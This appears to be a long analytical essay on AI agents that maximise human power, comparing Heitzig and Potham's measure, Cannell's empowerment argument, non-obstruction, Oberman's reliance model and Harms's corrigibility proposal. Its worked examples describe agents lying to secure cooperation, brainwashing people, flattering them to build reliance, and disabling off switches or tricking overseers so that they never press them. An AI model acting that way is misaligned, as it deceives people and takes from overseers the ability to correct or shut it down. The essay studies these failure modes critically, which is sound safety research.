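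Designers could give more weight to goals that people are likely to have. Heitzig and Potham suggest letting the agent learn these weights from what people do. A career would then probably get more weight than ice cream. Such an agent would fall between one that empowers people and one that learns their goals in an assistance game. But the more it learned, the more its behaviour would depend on having learned correctly, and it would do almost nothing to protect a goal whose weight had fallen close to zero.

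## Why an agent that maximises human power gains little from changing what people want

An agent whose score depends on people getting what they want can raise that score by making them want something easier. An agent that maximises human power has much less reason to do this. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent's score adds up a person's chances of reaching many possible goals, so the agent has no favourite among them.
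2. Moving her from one of these goals to another leaves the score unchanged.
3. False beliefs usually lower her chance of reaching whichever goal she has.
4. Her power includes the power to direct the agent, so the agent loses points if she can no longer steer it.

If these premises hold, the agent gains nothing by talking a person into a different goal, and usually loses by lying to her or weakening her control. Heitzig and Potham deliberately build in the first premise by requiring that a person's power stay the same if her chances of reaching any two goals are swapped.

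### Four goals, one of them easy

Suppose a person might have any of four goals. She can reach one of them for certain and each of the other three with a probability of 0.6, and she currently has one of the harder three. An agent that scores 1 point if she gets what she wants has an expected score of 0.6. Talking her into wanting the easy goal would raise that to 1, so the agent's incentive to do so is 0.4.

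For an agent that uses Heitzig and Potham's measure with ζ at 2, her power is the logarithm of the sum of the squared chances:

log₂(1² + 3 × 0.6²) = log₂(2.08) = 1.06 bits

This figure is the same whichever goal she holds, so the agent gains nothing by changing her mind, but it can gain by making the hard goals easier. If it raises her chance of reaching each of them to 0.8, her power rises to log₂(2.92), or 1.55 bits. The preference-satisfying agent would gain 0.2 points from giving the same help, half of what it could gain by changing her mind.

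Either agent could also try to change her mind with a lie, such as telling her that the three hard goals are out of reach. If she believes it and settles for the easy goal, the preference-satisfying agent still gains 0.4. The human-empowering agent has to consider how well she would do if she had each goal. She would no longer try for any of the hard ones, so three of the four chances fall to zero and her power falls from 1.06 bits to 0. In some other cases, a false belief does leave people with more power.

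Her control over the agent counts in the same way. If her chances of reaching the hard goals are 0.8 only because she can order the agent to help, then 0.49 of her 1.55 bits come from her power over the agent, and the agent would lose them by ignoring her. This gives the agent a reason to stay under her direction, but a weaker reason to let her get rid of it. Heitzig and Potham expect their agent to let people pause it in most cases, but usually to disable a button that would destroy it, because once destroyed it could never help them again.

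### When only her wishes change

Whether changing a person's goal changes her score depends on how the measure treats that goal. Heitzig and Potham's agent considers each possible goal in turn and never uses the one she really has. If someone brainwashes her into wanting only the easy goal, but she could still pursue the others as well as before if she wanted them, her power stays at 1.06 bits. The agent therefore has no incentive to brainwash her or to protect her from anyone else who wants to.

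Indifference offers less protection here than it might seem, because the agent doesn't always take the best action. Heitzig and Potham worry that their measure misses some aspects of power, and that an agent maximising it as hard as possible would sacrifice those aspects. They therefore have the agent choose each action *a* with a probability proportional to

2^(β_r × Q(a))

Q(a) is the long-term human power, in bits, that the agent expects after action a, and β_r sets how strictly the agent maximises Q. Two actions with the same Q are equally likely. If β_r is 5 and brainwashing someone would lower Q by 0.05 bits, perhaps because it wastes time, an agent choosing only between brainwashing them and leaving them alone would brainwash them 46 per cent of the time. A real agent would have many other options, so the figure would be lower. Still, an agent that gains nothing from manipulation may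 sometimes manipulate people by chance, unless something else in its objective discourages manipulation.

Brainwashing rarely changes only a person's goal, and its other effects often give the agent a reason to avoid it. In Heitzig and Potham's proposed model of human behaviour, people act partly from habit. Suppose brainwashing leaves a person with a habit of pursuing the easy goal half the time, whatever she wants. Her chance of reaching each hard goal falls to 0.3 and her power to 0.34 bits, so the agent loses 0.71 bits. This loss gives the agent a reason to avoid brainwashing that damages her ability to pursue other goals, but not to avoid changing her goal alone.

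The 2025 version of the design adds another barrier to changing what people want. When the agent forecasts what people will do, it assumes that their goals might change at any time, so it draws a new goal for each person at every step. It would therefore forecast that a goal it implanted now would be gone a step later. Heitzig and Potham included this assumption to make the agent easier to correct.

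#### Measures that use her real behaviour

Myers and colleagues use a measure called effective empowerment, which falls to zero if an agent persuades a person to press the same button every time. An agent that maximises this measure therefore has a reason not to narrow the range of things she wants.

But the agent also has a reason to broaden people's tastes. Someone who presses her favourite of four buttons 70 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent, has 1.36 bits of power. She would have 2 bits if she pressed all four equally often, so the agent would gain 0.64 bits by manipulating her into having no favourite.

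If the agent learns from the overseer's behaviour how much weight to give each goal, as Heitzig and Potham suggest, it can regain the incentive to change what she wants. In the four-goal example, equal weights give an average squared chance of 0.52. If the agent talks her into the easy goal and then updates its weights to match, the average rises to 1, and the agent gains 0.94 bits. Designers could avoid this by fixing the weights before the agent can influence her, as Armstrong and colleagues propose for learned goals in general.

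The table shows how a clean change of heart, after which she wants only the easy goal, affects each measure.

| Measure | How it assumes she behaves | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Channel capacity | In whatever way conveys the most information | None |
| Variance of end states | At random | None |
| POWER | By the best plan for each goal | None |
| Heitzig and Potham's W | As she would for each goal, mistakes included | None |
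| W with weights learned from her behaviour | As above, but her likelier goals count for more | Rises |
| Effective empowerment | As she really does | Falls |

### Commitments, orders and second thoughts

People can use an agent's help only if they know how it will respond to them. Suppose an agent offers a person two buttons that lead to different outcomes. If the buttons have no labels, she gets the outcome she wants half the time, and her power is log₂(2 × 0.5²), or −1 bit. With honest labels she always gets it, and her power is 1 bit. With the labels swapped, she always gets the wrong one. Her channel capacity is 1 bit in all three cases, so an agent that maximises channel capacity has no reason to label the buttons, let alone label them honestly.

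Heitzig and Potham prove a more general result for a single, perfectly rational person who thinks the agent might do anything it hasn't ruled out. If the agent can publicly bind itself to any plan, it does at least as well, and usually better, by committing to the plan it would have followed anyway. The agent's behaviour stays the same, but the person can now plan around it. An overseer also benefits, because she can check the agent's actions against its commitment. The proof requires binding commitments and doesn't cover people who misunderstand them.

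A complicated plan may be too long to explain, so the agent also has to decide what to communicate. If it can offer only a limited number of buttons, it can divide a person's possible goals into one group per button and give each button the plan that best serves its group. It then moves each goal to the button whose plan serves it best, improves the plans again, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. Spoken commands can work the same way. Heitzig and Potham argue that their agent would therefore act as an assistant that follows instructions, although it never tries to guess what anyone wants. But the agent would choose which commands exist, and someone with an unusual goal might find that none of them fits.

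#### Asking before acting

An agent that maximises human power also has to allow for mistaken orders. If a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time when choosing between two irreversible actions, A and B, the agent does best to ask her to confirm once. The table applies Heitzig and Potham's formula to this and other error rates, again with a discount of 1 per cent per step, and gives her discounted chance of getting what she wants.

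| Error rate | Obey at once | Ask once | Ask twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.985 | 0.980 | 0.970 |
| 10% | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.958 |
| 30% | 0.693 | 0.816 | 0.856 |
| 48% | 0.515 | 0.519 | 0.499 |

An agent should obey a very reliable person without asking her to confirm her instructions. As her error rate rises, more checking helps, but only up to a point, because she also makes mistakes when confirming and the agent has to start again more often.

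The same formula shows why this agent would question all orders equally. An agent that preferred one outcome would question only the orders it disliked, as the booking chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did when it learned to ask users whether they really wanted to travel in that weather. With an error rate of 10 per cent, an agent that always asks once gives the person 0.89 bits of power. If it questioned only orders for A and carried out orders for B at once, her chance of getting B when she wanted it would rise slightly, to 0.98, but her chance of getting A when she wanted it would fall to 0.87. Her power would then be only 0.78 bits, so the agent would do worse by favouring B.

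These results describe an agent that cares only about her power at the moment it makes the commitment. An agent that also cares about her later power has a further reason to delay, as with the voucher for the four trips.

### Power as a stand-in for what people want

Cannell (2022) argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more knowledge, wealth, health and influence. If a person plans far enough ahead, her best first steps are therefore the ones that increase her power, whatever her goal. An AI that empowered her would take those steps without having to learn her values. Cannell adds that the values least related to power are the most likely to change, so an AI that locked in a mistaken version of them could do lasting harm.

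Cannell accepts that what people want in the short term can differ from what increases their power. Someone who buys an expensive meal and eats it alone gives up some power for pleasure. He would have the AI learn people's short-term wishes and use empowerment for the long term, which is why his title includes the word "almost".

Charlie Steiner raises the sharpest objection in a comment on the essay. He argues that an AI that only wants him to be powerful doesn't care what he might use his power for, and would rather he didn't use it. It would do best to persuade him, or alter his mind, until he wanted power for its own sake. People who began with different values would all end up with the same ones. Another commenter imagines an AI that could spend Monday gathering resources to give a person on Tuesday, or could spend it brainwashing her to be hungrier for power, so that she gathers more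 herself from Tuesday on. The commenter doesn't see how the formula would favour the first option.

The four-goal example has a gap, as this objection shows. Changing the person's goal leaves her power unchanged that day, but it changes what she does next, which affects her power later. Suppose her present way of life gives her 1.06 bits of power a day, and saving everything would give her 1.55. An AI that converted her to saving on Monday would gain 0.49 bits on each later day, or 4.4 bits over nine days. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 agent mostly avoids this incentive, but only because it falsely assumes that her goals will change at every step anyway. It would still gain if it could turn saving into a habit.

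Cannell replies that an AI more capable than people would do better to create wealth for them than to brainwash them into creating it. This answers the Monday example fairly well, but not Steiner's worry about spending. However much wealth the AI creates, people can still give power away, and some do so on purpose, as when an environmentalist volunteers to be tied to a tree. To prevent that loss, the AI would have to change her mind or stop her.

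Cannell concedes that an empowering AI might want to make people as patient as it is, and describes "using some clever words to influence humans towards greater future empowerment" as an easy gain. He thinks such changes would probably be in people's long-term interest. But words that work by bypassing a person's judgement are manipulation, even if she ends up better off. Cannell also argues that the AI must preserve her identity, since otherwise it would be empowering somebody else. Steiner answers that the AI would treat identity as a test to pass, and change everything the test doesn't cover.

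Another commenter objects to channel capacity, the measure that Cannell starts from. An AI could maximise it by giving a person a box that encrypts her actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Her actions would determine what happened, but she couldn't use them to get what she wanted. With four outcomes and a code she can't read, she has 2 bits of channel capacity. On Heitzig and Potham's measure she has −2 bits, because her chance of reaching each goal is only ¼. The objection therefore applies to channel capacity but not to their measure, whereas Steiner's objection applies to any agent that can foresee how people's wishes affect their later power.

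### Leaving people no worse off for any goal

A stricter standard than maximising power is non-obstruction. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals if switching it on leaves people no worse at reaching any of them than leaving it off:

V_g(AI on) ≥ V_g(AI off) for every goal *g* in the set

Here V_g is how well people would do if they had goal *g*, given how they and the AI would really behave. The case for this standard is that people want to be able to correct an AI largely because they can't say exactly what they want and may get it wrong. An AI that obstructs none of the goals they might turn out to have therefore gives them much of what they hoped to gain from correction.

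The standard also rules out harmful manipulation without having to define it. If a shopper asks an AI which shoes to buy and would end up with blue ones no matter which she preferred at the start, the AI has probably manipulated her. It has also kept her from satisfying most of the preferences she might have had. In the four-goal example, an AI that talks the person into the easy goal and leaves her unable to pursue the others lowers three of her four chances of success, while an AI that raises her chances of reaching the hard goals from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers none of them.

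Maximising power is more permissive than non-obstruction, because it rewards an agent for serving one goal well and neglecting another. The agent would gain 0.2 bits by raising one hard goal from 0.6 to 1 and letting another fall from 0.6 to 0.2, a trade that non-obstruction forbids. But non-obstruction is a way of judging AI systems, and designers couldn't easily use it as an objective, because nobody can work out how people would act for every goal they might have.

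The main weakness of non-obstruction is that it can forbid honest advice. Suppose a person can't yet tell whether she wants P or Q, and would follow the same plan either way. The plan scores 100 if she turns out to want Q and 40 if she wants P. The AI knows another plan that scores 99 for Q and 95 for P. She would surely want to hear about it. But switching would leave her 1 point worse off if she really wants Q, so a strictly non-obstructive AI can't tell her about it. A human-empowering agent would tell her. If we treat the scores as percentage chances of success, the new plan raises her power by 0.7 bits.

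One fix is to compare the AI's effect with how well people would do if the AI were off but they knew everything it knows. The AI could then no longer pass the test by keeping people ignorant, but the comparison becomes even harder to calculate. The baseline is also a problem if people who left this AI off would switch on a different one that destroyed the world, because this AI could then destroy the world itself and still count as non-obstructive.

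### What the argument takes for granted

The argument against lying to people holds only if the agent can predict what the lie would do. In the four-goal example, the agent loses 1.06 bits by telling the person that the hard goals are out of reach, because it expects her to believe the lie and give up. If its model wrongly predicted that she would try anyway, the lie would seem harmless. Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models that lead to wishful thinking, particularly about how people behave. They call for thorough, independent attempts to break the whole approach.

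The set of goals also has to be broad. Heitzig and Potham require that whatever happens fulfils at least one goal, but this doesn't ensure breadth. A set containing only the goal "something happens" would meet the requirement, and everyone would always have 0 bits of power. Leaving out particular goals is a more realistic danger. Suppose the set covers careers, travel and health but not replacing the agent with a competitor's. The agent could then deceive people about the competitor without losing any points, as long as the lie didn't affect their other goals. Goals about the agent itself are therefore especially important to an overseer, but a list of things people want from life might well omit them.

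Finally, the agent must actually have human power as its objective. One commenter on Cannell's essay doubts that an AI would learn a sound concept of empowerment from everyday examples, and asks how anyone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. The commenter also points out that simple training signals can fail to produce the intended behaviour. A person who feels bad when someone else is helpless can help, but can also look away or stop caring about the other person. Any signal designers use to make an AI care about people's power would have to reliably lead it to help.

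It would also be hard to tell whether they had succeeded. Cannell expects an AI that wants power for people and one that wants it for itself to begin with similar plans, since both first need knowledge and resources. He thinks it may be very difficult to distinguish the two by what they do or say, so he looks to tests in simulated worlds and tools for examining an AI's internal workings. Until such methods are reliable, an overseer who watched an agent gather resources would have little evidence about whether it meant to empower her or itself.

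## What manipulation a human-empowering agent may still engage in

Even an agent that maximises human power will sometimes gain by misleading people. It has little to gain from changing what they want, but some lies and restrictions leave people with more power, at least as the agent measures it. Heitzig and Potham (2026) describe several such cases, but they doubt whether the effects are undesirable, because the agent would do these things only when they increase total human power. That defence works only if the agent's measure captures everything important about power, and they say it almost certainly doesn't.

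### Lies that help people cooperate

Suppose two farmers share an irrigation channel, which silts up unless both clear it. Each would rather leave the work to the other, so neither does it, and each has a 0.4 chance of reaching each of her four possible goals. An agent then tells each farmer that her neighbour will cut off her water if she shirks. This is mostly untrue, but both farmers believe it and clear the channel, which raises their chance of reaching each goal to 0.8. By Heitzig and Potham's measure, with ζ = 2, each farmer's power rises from log₂(4 × 0.4²) = −0.64 bits to log₂(4 × 0.8²) = 1.36 bits, a gain of 2 bits.

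Heitzig and Potham say their agent might create false beliefs like this when people who understood each other correctly would settle into behaviour that is bad for all of them. But the agent's incentive to lie is smaller than 2 bits, because it could also help the farmers honestly, for instance by drafting an agreement with fines for shirking. If running the agreement takes some of the farmers' time and leaves their chances at 0.7, each has 0.97 bits, and the lie is worth only 0.39 bits more. If the agreement worked as well as the lie, the incentive would be zero.

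The risk of discovery weakens the incentive further. Suppose the farmers would stop trusting each other if they found out, and their chances would fall to 0.2. An agent that averaged bits would prefer the agreement if it thought the chance of discovery was above about 10 per cent. Heitzig and Potham's agent gives extra weight to bad outcomes. With the exponents ξ, η and ρ (rho, which sets its dislike of uncertainty) all at 1, each bit a person loses doubles the agent's penalty at that moment, and the threshold falls to about 2 per cent.

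The measure may not count some of the farmers' losses. One of them might have sold her land if she had known that only an invented threat kept the channel open, and both now think worse of a neighbour who never threatened them.

To discourage such lies, Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty for the gap between what people expect of each other and what the agent's own model predicts. The gap is a divergence, which can be measured in bits. If a farmer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that her neighbour would cut off her water, and the agent's model puts it at 30 per cent, the divergence is

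0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.7) = 1.15 bits

If the designers subtracted this from her power bit for bit, the agent would lose three times what it gains by choosing the lie over the agreement. The penalty would also give the agent a reason to tell people what it knows about how others will behave.

However, the penalty misses lies that come true because people believe them. If each farmer would clear the channel as long as the other did, the agent could falsely tell each that the other had already agreed. Both would then turn up, as the other expected, so the agent would incur no penalty. The penalty also covers only beliefs about other people, so the agent could still lie about itself or the rest of the world. And because it compares people's beliefs with the agent's model, an agent with a mistaken model would have a reason to spread the mistake.

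### Buttons that stop the agent

Heitzig and Potham also work out when their agent would disable its own off switches. In their model, a person has more power while the agent helps her than while it is paused or gone. A working pause button adds 1 bit to her power because she can choose whether the agent runs. A working destroy button adds another bit. But the agent also expects her to use these buttons, and she loses its help when she does.

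Suppose she has 3 bits with the agent's help and 1 bit without it, the agent discounts the future by 1 per cent per step, and ξ, η and ρ are all 1. The agent leaves the pause button working if it expects to spend less than about 34 per cent of its time paused. It is much less tolerant of the destroy button. An agent that expects to spend 10 per cent of its time paused leaves the destroy button working only if it thinks the chance of her pressing it is below about 0.1 per cent per step.

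A more helpful agent is harder to pause. If its help is worth 3 bits instead of 2, the 34 per cent limit falls to 14 per cent. In Heitzig and Potham's numerical example, with 100 bits with help and 90 without, the agent keeps the pause button if it expects to be paused less than about one step in 11. That limit is probably too high, because their proof scores each moment by raising the number of bits to a negative power, while the objective defined in the paper makes the penalty grow exponentially as bits are lost. Under that objective, with the exponents at 1, the limit would be about one step in 1,000.

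Openly disabling a button isn't manipulation, but if the designers protect the buttons, the agent's alternative is to influence the overseer who might press them. Suppose the agent in the 3-bit example expects a 1 per cent chance per step that the overseer will destroy it. It would gain 1.7 bits of long-term power by disabling the destroy button, and 2.7 bits by leaving the button working but making sure she never presses it. It could do this by convincing her that her records would disappear along with the agent. Deceiving her gains the agent more because the measure still counts the button as one of her options. She would press it if destroying the agent were her goal.

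If the agent keeps its overseer from destroying it, she loses her last means of correcting an agent that has gone wrong. She is most likely to want that option when the agent has misjudged its own usefulness. The designers could remove most of what the agent gains by preventing its destruction if they kept a replacement ready, with the same buttons. She would then lose little by destroying the agent, and it would have little reason to stop her.

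### Dangerous tools and helpful dependence

The agent may also keep dangerous things from people. Suppose a tool would raise a person's power from 2 bits to 2.5, but she might injure herself with it and be left with 0 bits. With the exponents set to 1, the agent provides the tool only if it estimates the risk of injury at below about 9 per cent. Heitzig and Potham expect it to be even less likely to provide tools that could harm other people, because its objective penalises inequality.

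If the agent openly refuses to give her the tool, she can argue with it or look elsewhere. If it thinks she would find the tool elsewhere, it has a reason to hide that the tool exists. But it can often do better honestly, by offering training or a safer version. If the risk is 15 per cent and training would cut it to 2 per cent, giving her the tool with training is worth 2.37 bits to the agent, compared with 2 bits for keeping it from her. The incentive to deceive her remains only when neither training nor a safer version is available.

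Dependence is harder to prevent, because the agent counts its own help as part of a person's power. Suppose the agent can do everything for her, which gives her 3 bits of power while the agent works and 1 bit if it fails. If it instead spent some of its time teaching her, she would have 2.8 bits while it works and 2.5 if it fails. An agent that never expects to fail will do everything for her, but it gains only 0.2 bits by doing so, and only because teaching takes time. Unlike a company that sells subscriptions, it gains nothing from dependence itself. Still, the 0.2 bits give it a reason to tell her that a task is too hard for her when she could learn it.

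Heitzig and Potham suggested in 2025 that designers could make the agent assume it might start acting at random or even against human power. The 2026 paper adds that it might stop working. In the teaching example, the agent switches to teaching if it assumes it will be out of action more than about 5 per cent of the time. A reliable agent would fail far less often, so the designers would have to give it a false belief about itself. That belief would also make it withhold help that people could safely rely on.

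### People who want only power

Objecting to Cannell's essay, Charlie Steiner argued that an empowering AI would change people so that they kept their power rather than used it. Suppose an agent can give someone a habit of saving money. The habit makes everything else she might do harder, so her chance of reaching each goal falls from 0.9 to 0.8, and her power falls by 0.34 bits. After a year, her savings double the number of goals she can reach, which adds 1 bit. An agent that maximizes the sum of her daily power therefore gains from creating the habit if it looks more than about 18 months ahead.

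Cannell, who argues for empowerment, conceded in a 2026 discussion that manipulation could sometimes maximise long-term human potential. An agent that manipulated people for this reason would be working as designed, so its designers couldn't blame faulty training or a mistake in its model.

A person manipulated into saving money loses whatever she would have spent it on, and she may never complain, because she now thinks she wants to save. Adding goals such as having a child or giving the money away would help only a little. The agent would have a reason to keep those things possible for her, but no reason to want her to do them. Making the agent less patient would work better, though it would also make the agent give less weight to harm in the distant future.

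### Which of these consequences are mild

Whether a consequence is mild depends on how much people lose, whether they can reverse it, whether they can still notice and correct it, and whether it compounds. For comparison, the last row of the table shows an agent with a fixed outcome goal, such as the one that earns a point a day and faces a stop on day 40.

| What the agent does | Size of the loss | Reversible? | Can people notice and correct it? | Does it compound? |
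|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies about other people to secure cooperation | Small unless trust collapses | Mostly, by telling the truth | With difficulty, since the lie seems to work | If it takes more lies to sustain |
| Disables its pause button | Moderate | Yes, if someone else can restore the button | Easy to notice | Only if other faults go uncorrected |
| Disables its destroy button, or tricks people into never pressing it | Large if the agent is faulty | Perhaps not | Disabling is easy to notice, trickery is not | Only if other faults go uncorrected |
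| Openly withholds a dangerous tool | Small | Yes | Yes | No |
| Makes people dependent | Small at first | Slowly, by relearning | With difficulty | Yes |
| Makes people value only power | Very large | Perhaps not, since they no longer want to | Hardly at all | Yes |
| Pursues a fixed outcome | As large as suits its goal | Not if the agent can prevent it | Only if the agent fails to prevent it | Yes |

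Openly withholding a dangerous tool is mild by all four tests. Disabling the pause button is fairly mild if someone outside the agent's control can restore it. Lying to the farmers once would probably do little harm, but a standing policy of such lies would be more serious, because people who knew of it could no longer trust what the agent told them about each other. Disabling the destroy button isn't mild, because people may need it to correct the agent's other mistakes. Making people value only power fails all four tests.

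The agent with the fixed goal could do all of these things too, and it has a more general reason to. Anything that stops people from noticing or correcting its behaviour may help it keep running, and its score doesn't depend on what else they lose. A human-empowering agent usually loses points for leaving people less able to notice and correct problems, so it has fewer harmful options worth taking, although the worst could still be very harmful.

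### How small losses add up

Small losses of power can add up to a serious one. If a person's chance of reaching each of her goals falls by 1 per cent a week, her power falls by only 0.029 bits a week, which she would hardly notice. After two years, she would have lost 3 bits, which is like going from eight options to one.

A human-empowering agent that foresaw such a loss would try to avoid it, but not very hard. It reliably avoids large losses, but is almost as likely to cause a small one as not. Suppose Heitzig and Potham's agent, with β_r at 5 as before, decides each week whether to give her a nudge that permanently lowers her power by 0.029 bits. Because it doesn't always take the best action, it will nudge her in about 47 per cent of weeks, and after two years she will have lost 1.4 bits.

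In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that AI systems that try to do what people intend will normally cause a gradual loss of human agency. Such a system looks for actions that people will accept. If people's problems are complex, it may be easier to simplify what people want than to solve the problems. People would then have fewer and fewer real choices, even if the system never lied to them or sought power for itself.

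They also doubt that people would notice, citing psychological research in which people felt in control of things they hadn't caused, preferred actions with an immediate effect, and explained actions they hadn't taken. In their simulations, AI systems that could affect simulated people's values changed those people's goals drastically, even when other influences were ten to a hundred times stronger. They suggest a hard limit on how far an AI system may influence people's values.

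Mitelut and colleagues conclude that designers should measure people's agency separately from reward and penalise its loss. They define a person's agency as the total value of the goals open to her. A goal's value depends on how much it would contribute to her well-being and how well she could achieve it. To stop a gain in one goal from offsetting a loss in another, they multiply the remaining value of any goal that has declined by a penalty factor. Suppose she has two goals worth 5 each, and an action would raise one to 9 and lower the other to 2. Without the penalty, the total would rise from 10 to 11. With a penalty factor of 0.5, it would be 9 + 0.5 × 2 = 10, so the action would no longer be an improvement.

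But the penalty disappears when a goal is lost completely. If the action raises one goal to 11 and reduces the other to 0, the total is 11 whatever the penalty factor, because the factor multiplies zero. The formula therefore rewards the kind of trade it was meant to prevent. Heitzig and Potham's measure has a similar weakness, since it allows the agent to serve one goal well and neglect another.

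A human-empowering agent comes close to what Mitelut and colleagues ask for, because its objective directly includes people's ability to pursue their goals. The paper's argument is therefore stronger against systems that learn to win acceptance. But its doubts about people's sense of control apply to both kinds of system. If people can't sense that they are losing power, they will not correct an agent whose measure of their power fails to capture the loss.

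#### An adviser that builds up reliance

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives a mathematical model of gradual loss of control. An AI adviser can only send messages. The person follows its advice with a certain probability, her reliance, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Her reliance changes from round to round:

next reliance = (1 − fading) × reliance + build-up × (1 − reliance)

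The adviser's reward is the approval of the person it advises. In each round, it can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that flatters her and makes her rely on it more. The flattering answer gets less approval in that round, but as she comes to rely on the adviser, she will question it less and rate all its later answers higher. Flattery therefore increases the adviser's total reward only if the relationship lasts long enough.

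In Oberman's main example, flattering a person loses the adviser 0.1 points of approval in the current round. If she starts with no reliance on the adviser, the first flattery raises her reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 points to every later round. Her reliance doesn't fade, and the adviser discounts the future by 5 per cent per round. Flattering her at the start therefore brings in 0.097 points later in a session of 15 rounds and 0.102 in a session of 16. Only the second figure exceeds the 0.1 points lost, so the best adviser never flatters in sessions of up to 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. If the relationship never ends, it flatters her for 64 rounds, until she follows its advice 47 per cent of the time. With a discount of 1 per cent, it continues for 229 rounds, until she follows it 90 per cent of the time.

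A safety check might require that no single message change the person's behaviour by more than her current level of reliance allows. Oberman shows that every message passes this check automatically, while her reliance keeps growing. Resetting the relationship before flattery can gain the adviser more than it loses removes the incentive to flatter. An outside cap on reliance limits how much control she can lose from then on, but not the cumulative harm from steering. If her reliance stays at 5 per cent and the adviser always steers her towards something irreversible, the chance that she has avoided it after 100 rounds is only 0.6 per cent.

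The model is deliberately simple, treating reliance as a single number and assuming that reliance raises approval. The person can follow the advice but can't learn anything else from it, so she can't infer from a recommended route that there is traffic and choose a third route. Her goals and her unaided skill never change. Some of the results assume that the adviser can recommend anything she could do herself. Oberman didn't test any of this on people, so the 15-round limit illustrates how a threshold arises but is little guide to how long a real conversation should last.

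Oberman contrasts his adviser, which seeks approval, with the human-empowering agent that Heitzig and Potham propose. This agent would gain from a person's reliance only if its advice helped her. Suppose she has a 0.6 chance of reaching each of four goals on her own and a 0.9 chance if she always follows the agent's advice. Her power is 0.53 bits on her own and 1.70 bits with the advice, so the agent gains up to 1.17 bits by getting her to rely on it.

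Even good advice can leave a person vulnerable to her adviser. Oberman describes a benevolent adviser that only recommends what the person would have chosen anyway. She gets everything she would have got alone, but the more she relies on the adviser, the less she could secure if it turned against her. He measures her power by what she can guarantee whatever the adviser does. Heitzig and Potham measure it by how their agent is expected to behave, so their measure shows no loss of power when the agent expects to stay helpful. The agent's score would reflect some of this danger if the agent were made to assume that it might turn against people.

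### What the designers can adjust

Heitzig and Potham's 2026 paper also mentions undesirable effects that need no deception. The agent might gain more power for itself than it gives to people, for instance by doing research and sharing results that only it can understand. It might also shift power between people or from one time to another, and experiments have shown that helping one person can disempower a bystander. The table shows how changing the objective's parameters affects the examples above. Most changes that reduce one problem make another worse.

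| Change | What improves | What gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent less patient (lower γ_r) | It gains less from turning people into savers | It gives less weight to distant harm, including dependence |
| Make it assume people's goals lose value faster with delay (lower γ_h) | It has more reason to carry out orders promptly | It neglects goals that take years |
| Strengthen its preference for reliable options (ζ from 2 to 3) | It offers fewer, more dependable choices | Its gain from lying to the farmers instead of drafting an agreement rises from 0.39 to 0.58 bits |
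| Protect the least powerful more (ξ from 1 to 2) | It is less willing to take power from people who have little | The share of time it will tolerate being paused falls from 34 to 20 per cent |
| Even out power over time more (η from 1 to 2) | It is less willing to trade bad years for good ones | The same fall from 34 to 20 per cent |
| Strengthen its dislike of uncertainty (ρ from 1 to 2) | It stops lying to the farmers if the chance of discovery is above 0.3 per cent instead of 2 | It takes fewer risks that people might welcome |
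| Make it maximise more strictly (β_r from 5 to 100) | It gives the harmful weekly nudge in 12 per cent of weeks instead of 47 | It exploits any flaw in the measure harder |

None of these parameters removes the incentive to lie about other people when the lie is safe and works better than any honest alternative. To remove that incentive, Heitzig and Potham rely on the separate penalty for false expectations.

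Another option is to use human power as a limit instead of a target. The agent would help people in some other way, such as by learning their goals, but could take only actions that it expects to keep total human power from falling in the long run. If the farmers' power was already high enough, the agent would gain nothing by lying to raise it further. But its other objective could still give it a reason to manipulate people in ways that didn't lower total human power.

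## Agents built to stay correctable by one principal

A human-empowering agent tries to help everyone whose power it counts, and it may disable a button that would destroy it. In 2024, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a narrower aim, Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST), in a series of essays that opens with *0. CAST*. A CAST agent serves one principal, the person or group it answers to, and its only aim is to give that principal the power to correct it.

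Earlier designs gave an agent a useful goal, such as curing cancer, and then tried to make it accept correction, which the useful goal gives it reasons to resist. Harms's agent has no goal besides staying correctable, so it works on cancer only if its principal tells it to. A human-empowering agent would have a reason to cure cancer unasked, because illness takes away people's options. Even if Harms's agent were certain that its principal wanted a cure, it would at most give her the means to bring one about if she chose to. It treats any large change to the world as bad until she has approved it.

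*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) applies the idea to language models and gives short examples of corrigible behavior. An agent that finds the fridge door open should close it and tell its principal, because she can warm the food up later but can't make spoiled food fresh. An agent told to draw cats should draw them even if cat pictures seem to have nothing to do with its principal's power to correct it, because her orders are one of her means of correcting it, and ignoring even one would weaken them. But an agent told to throw away everything in the pantry isn't being corrigible if it gives the unexpired tins to a food bank, because it is pursuing something other than her control.

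The design leaves all moral judgement to the principal, so an agent that refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust falls short of it. Potham and Harms therefore want certified principals, audits, and technical limits that block some actions whatever the principal commands. Those limits would have to come from outside the agent's single aim. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Harms called the agenda "extremely dangerous" and said it would be much wiser to slow AI research down, if possible.

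The 2025 paper is a research plan and reports no experiments. Potham and Harms want to train models of 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters on examples of correctable behaviour and then test whether a new order overrides an old one. Their training material uses the invented word "anapartistic" because language models associate "corrigible" with ethical reasoning and with balancing many people's interests.

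They also hope that a nearly correctable agent would help its principal fix its remaining faults. Harms became less confident of this in 2025, because an agent whose behaviour is nearly right might still need a completely different design to become fully correctable. Testing also removes the visible faults first, and can leave their causes in place. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, his former colleague Jeremy Gillen doubts that an early attempt at the proposal would make a superintelligent AI behave any better. Harms still considers the proposal the most plausible route.

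### Harms's measure of correctability

Harms also tried to write the aim as a formula. It starts from the principal's power, which is how much better the world turns out, by her values, when she acts on those values than when she acts on different ones:

power = average of v(outcome when she acts on v) − average of v(outcome when she acts on v′)

Here v and v′ are two sets of values drawn independently from a fixed list of possibilities, with simpler values more likely. In both averages, everything about her except her actions reflects v′, including her facial expressions. The agent therefore gets no credit for reading her wishes from her face.

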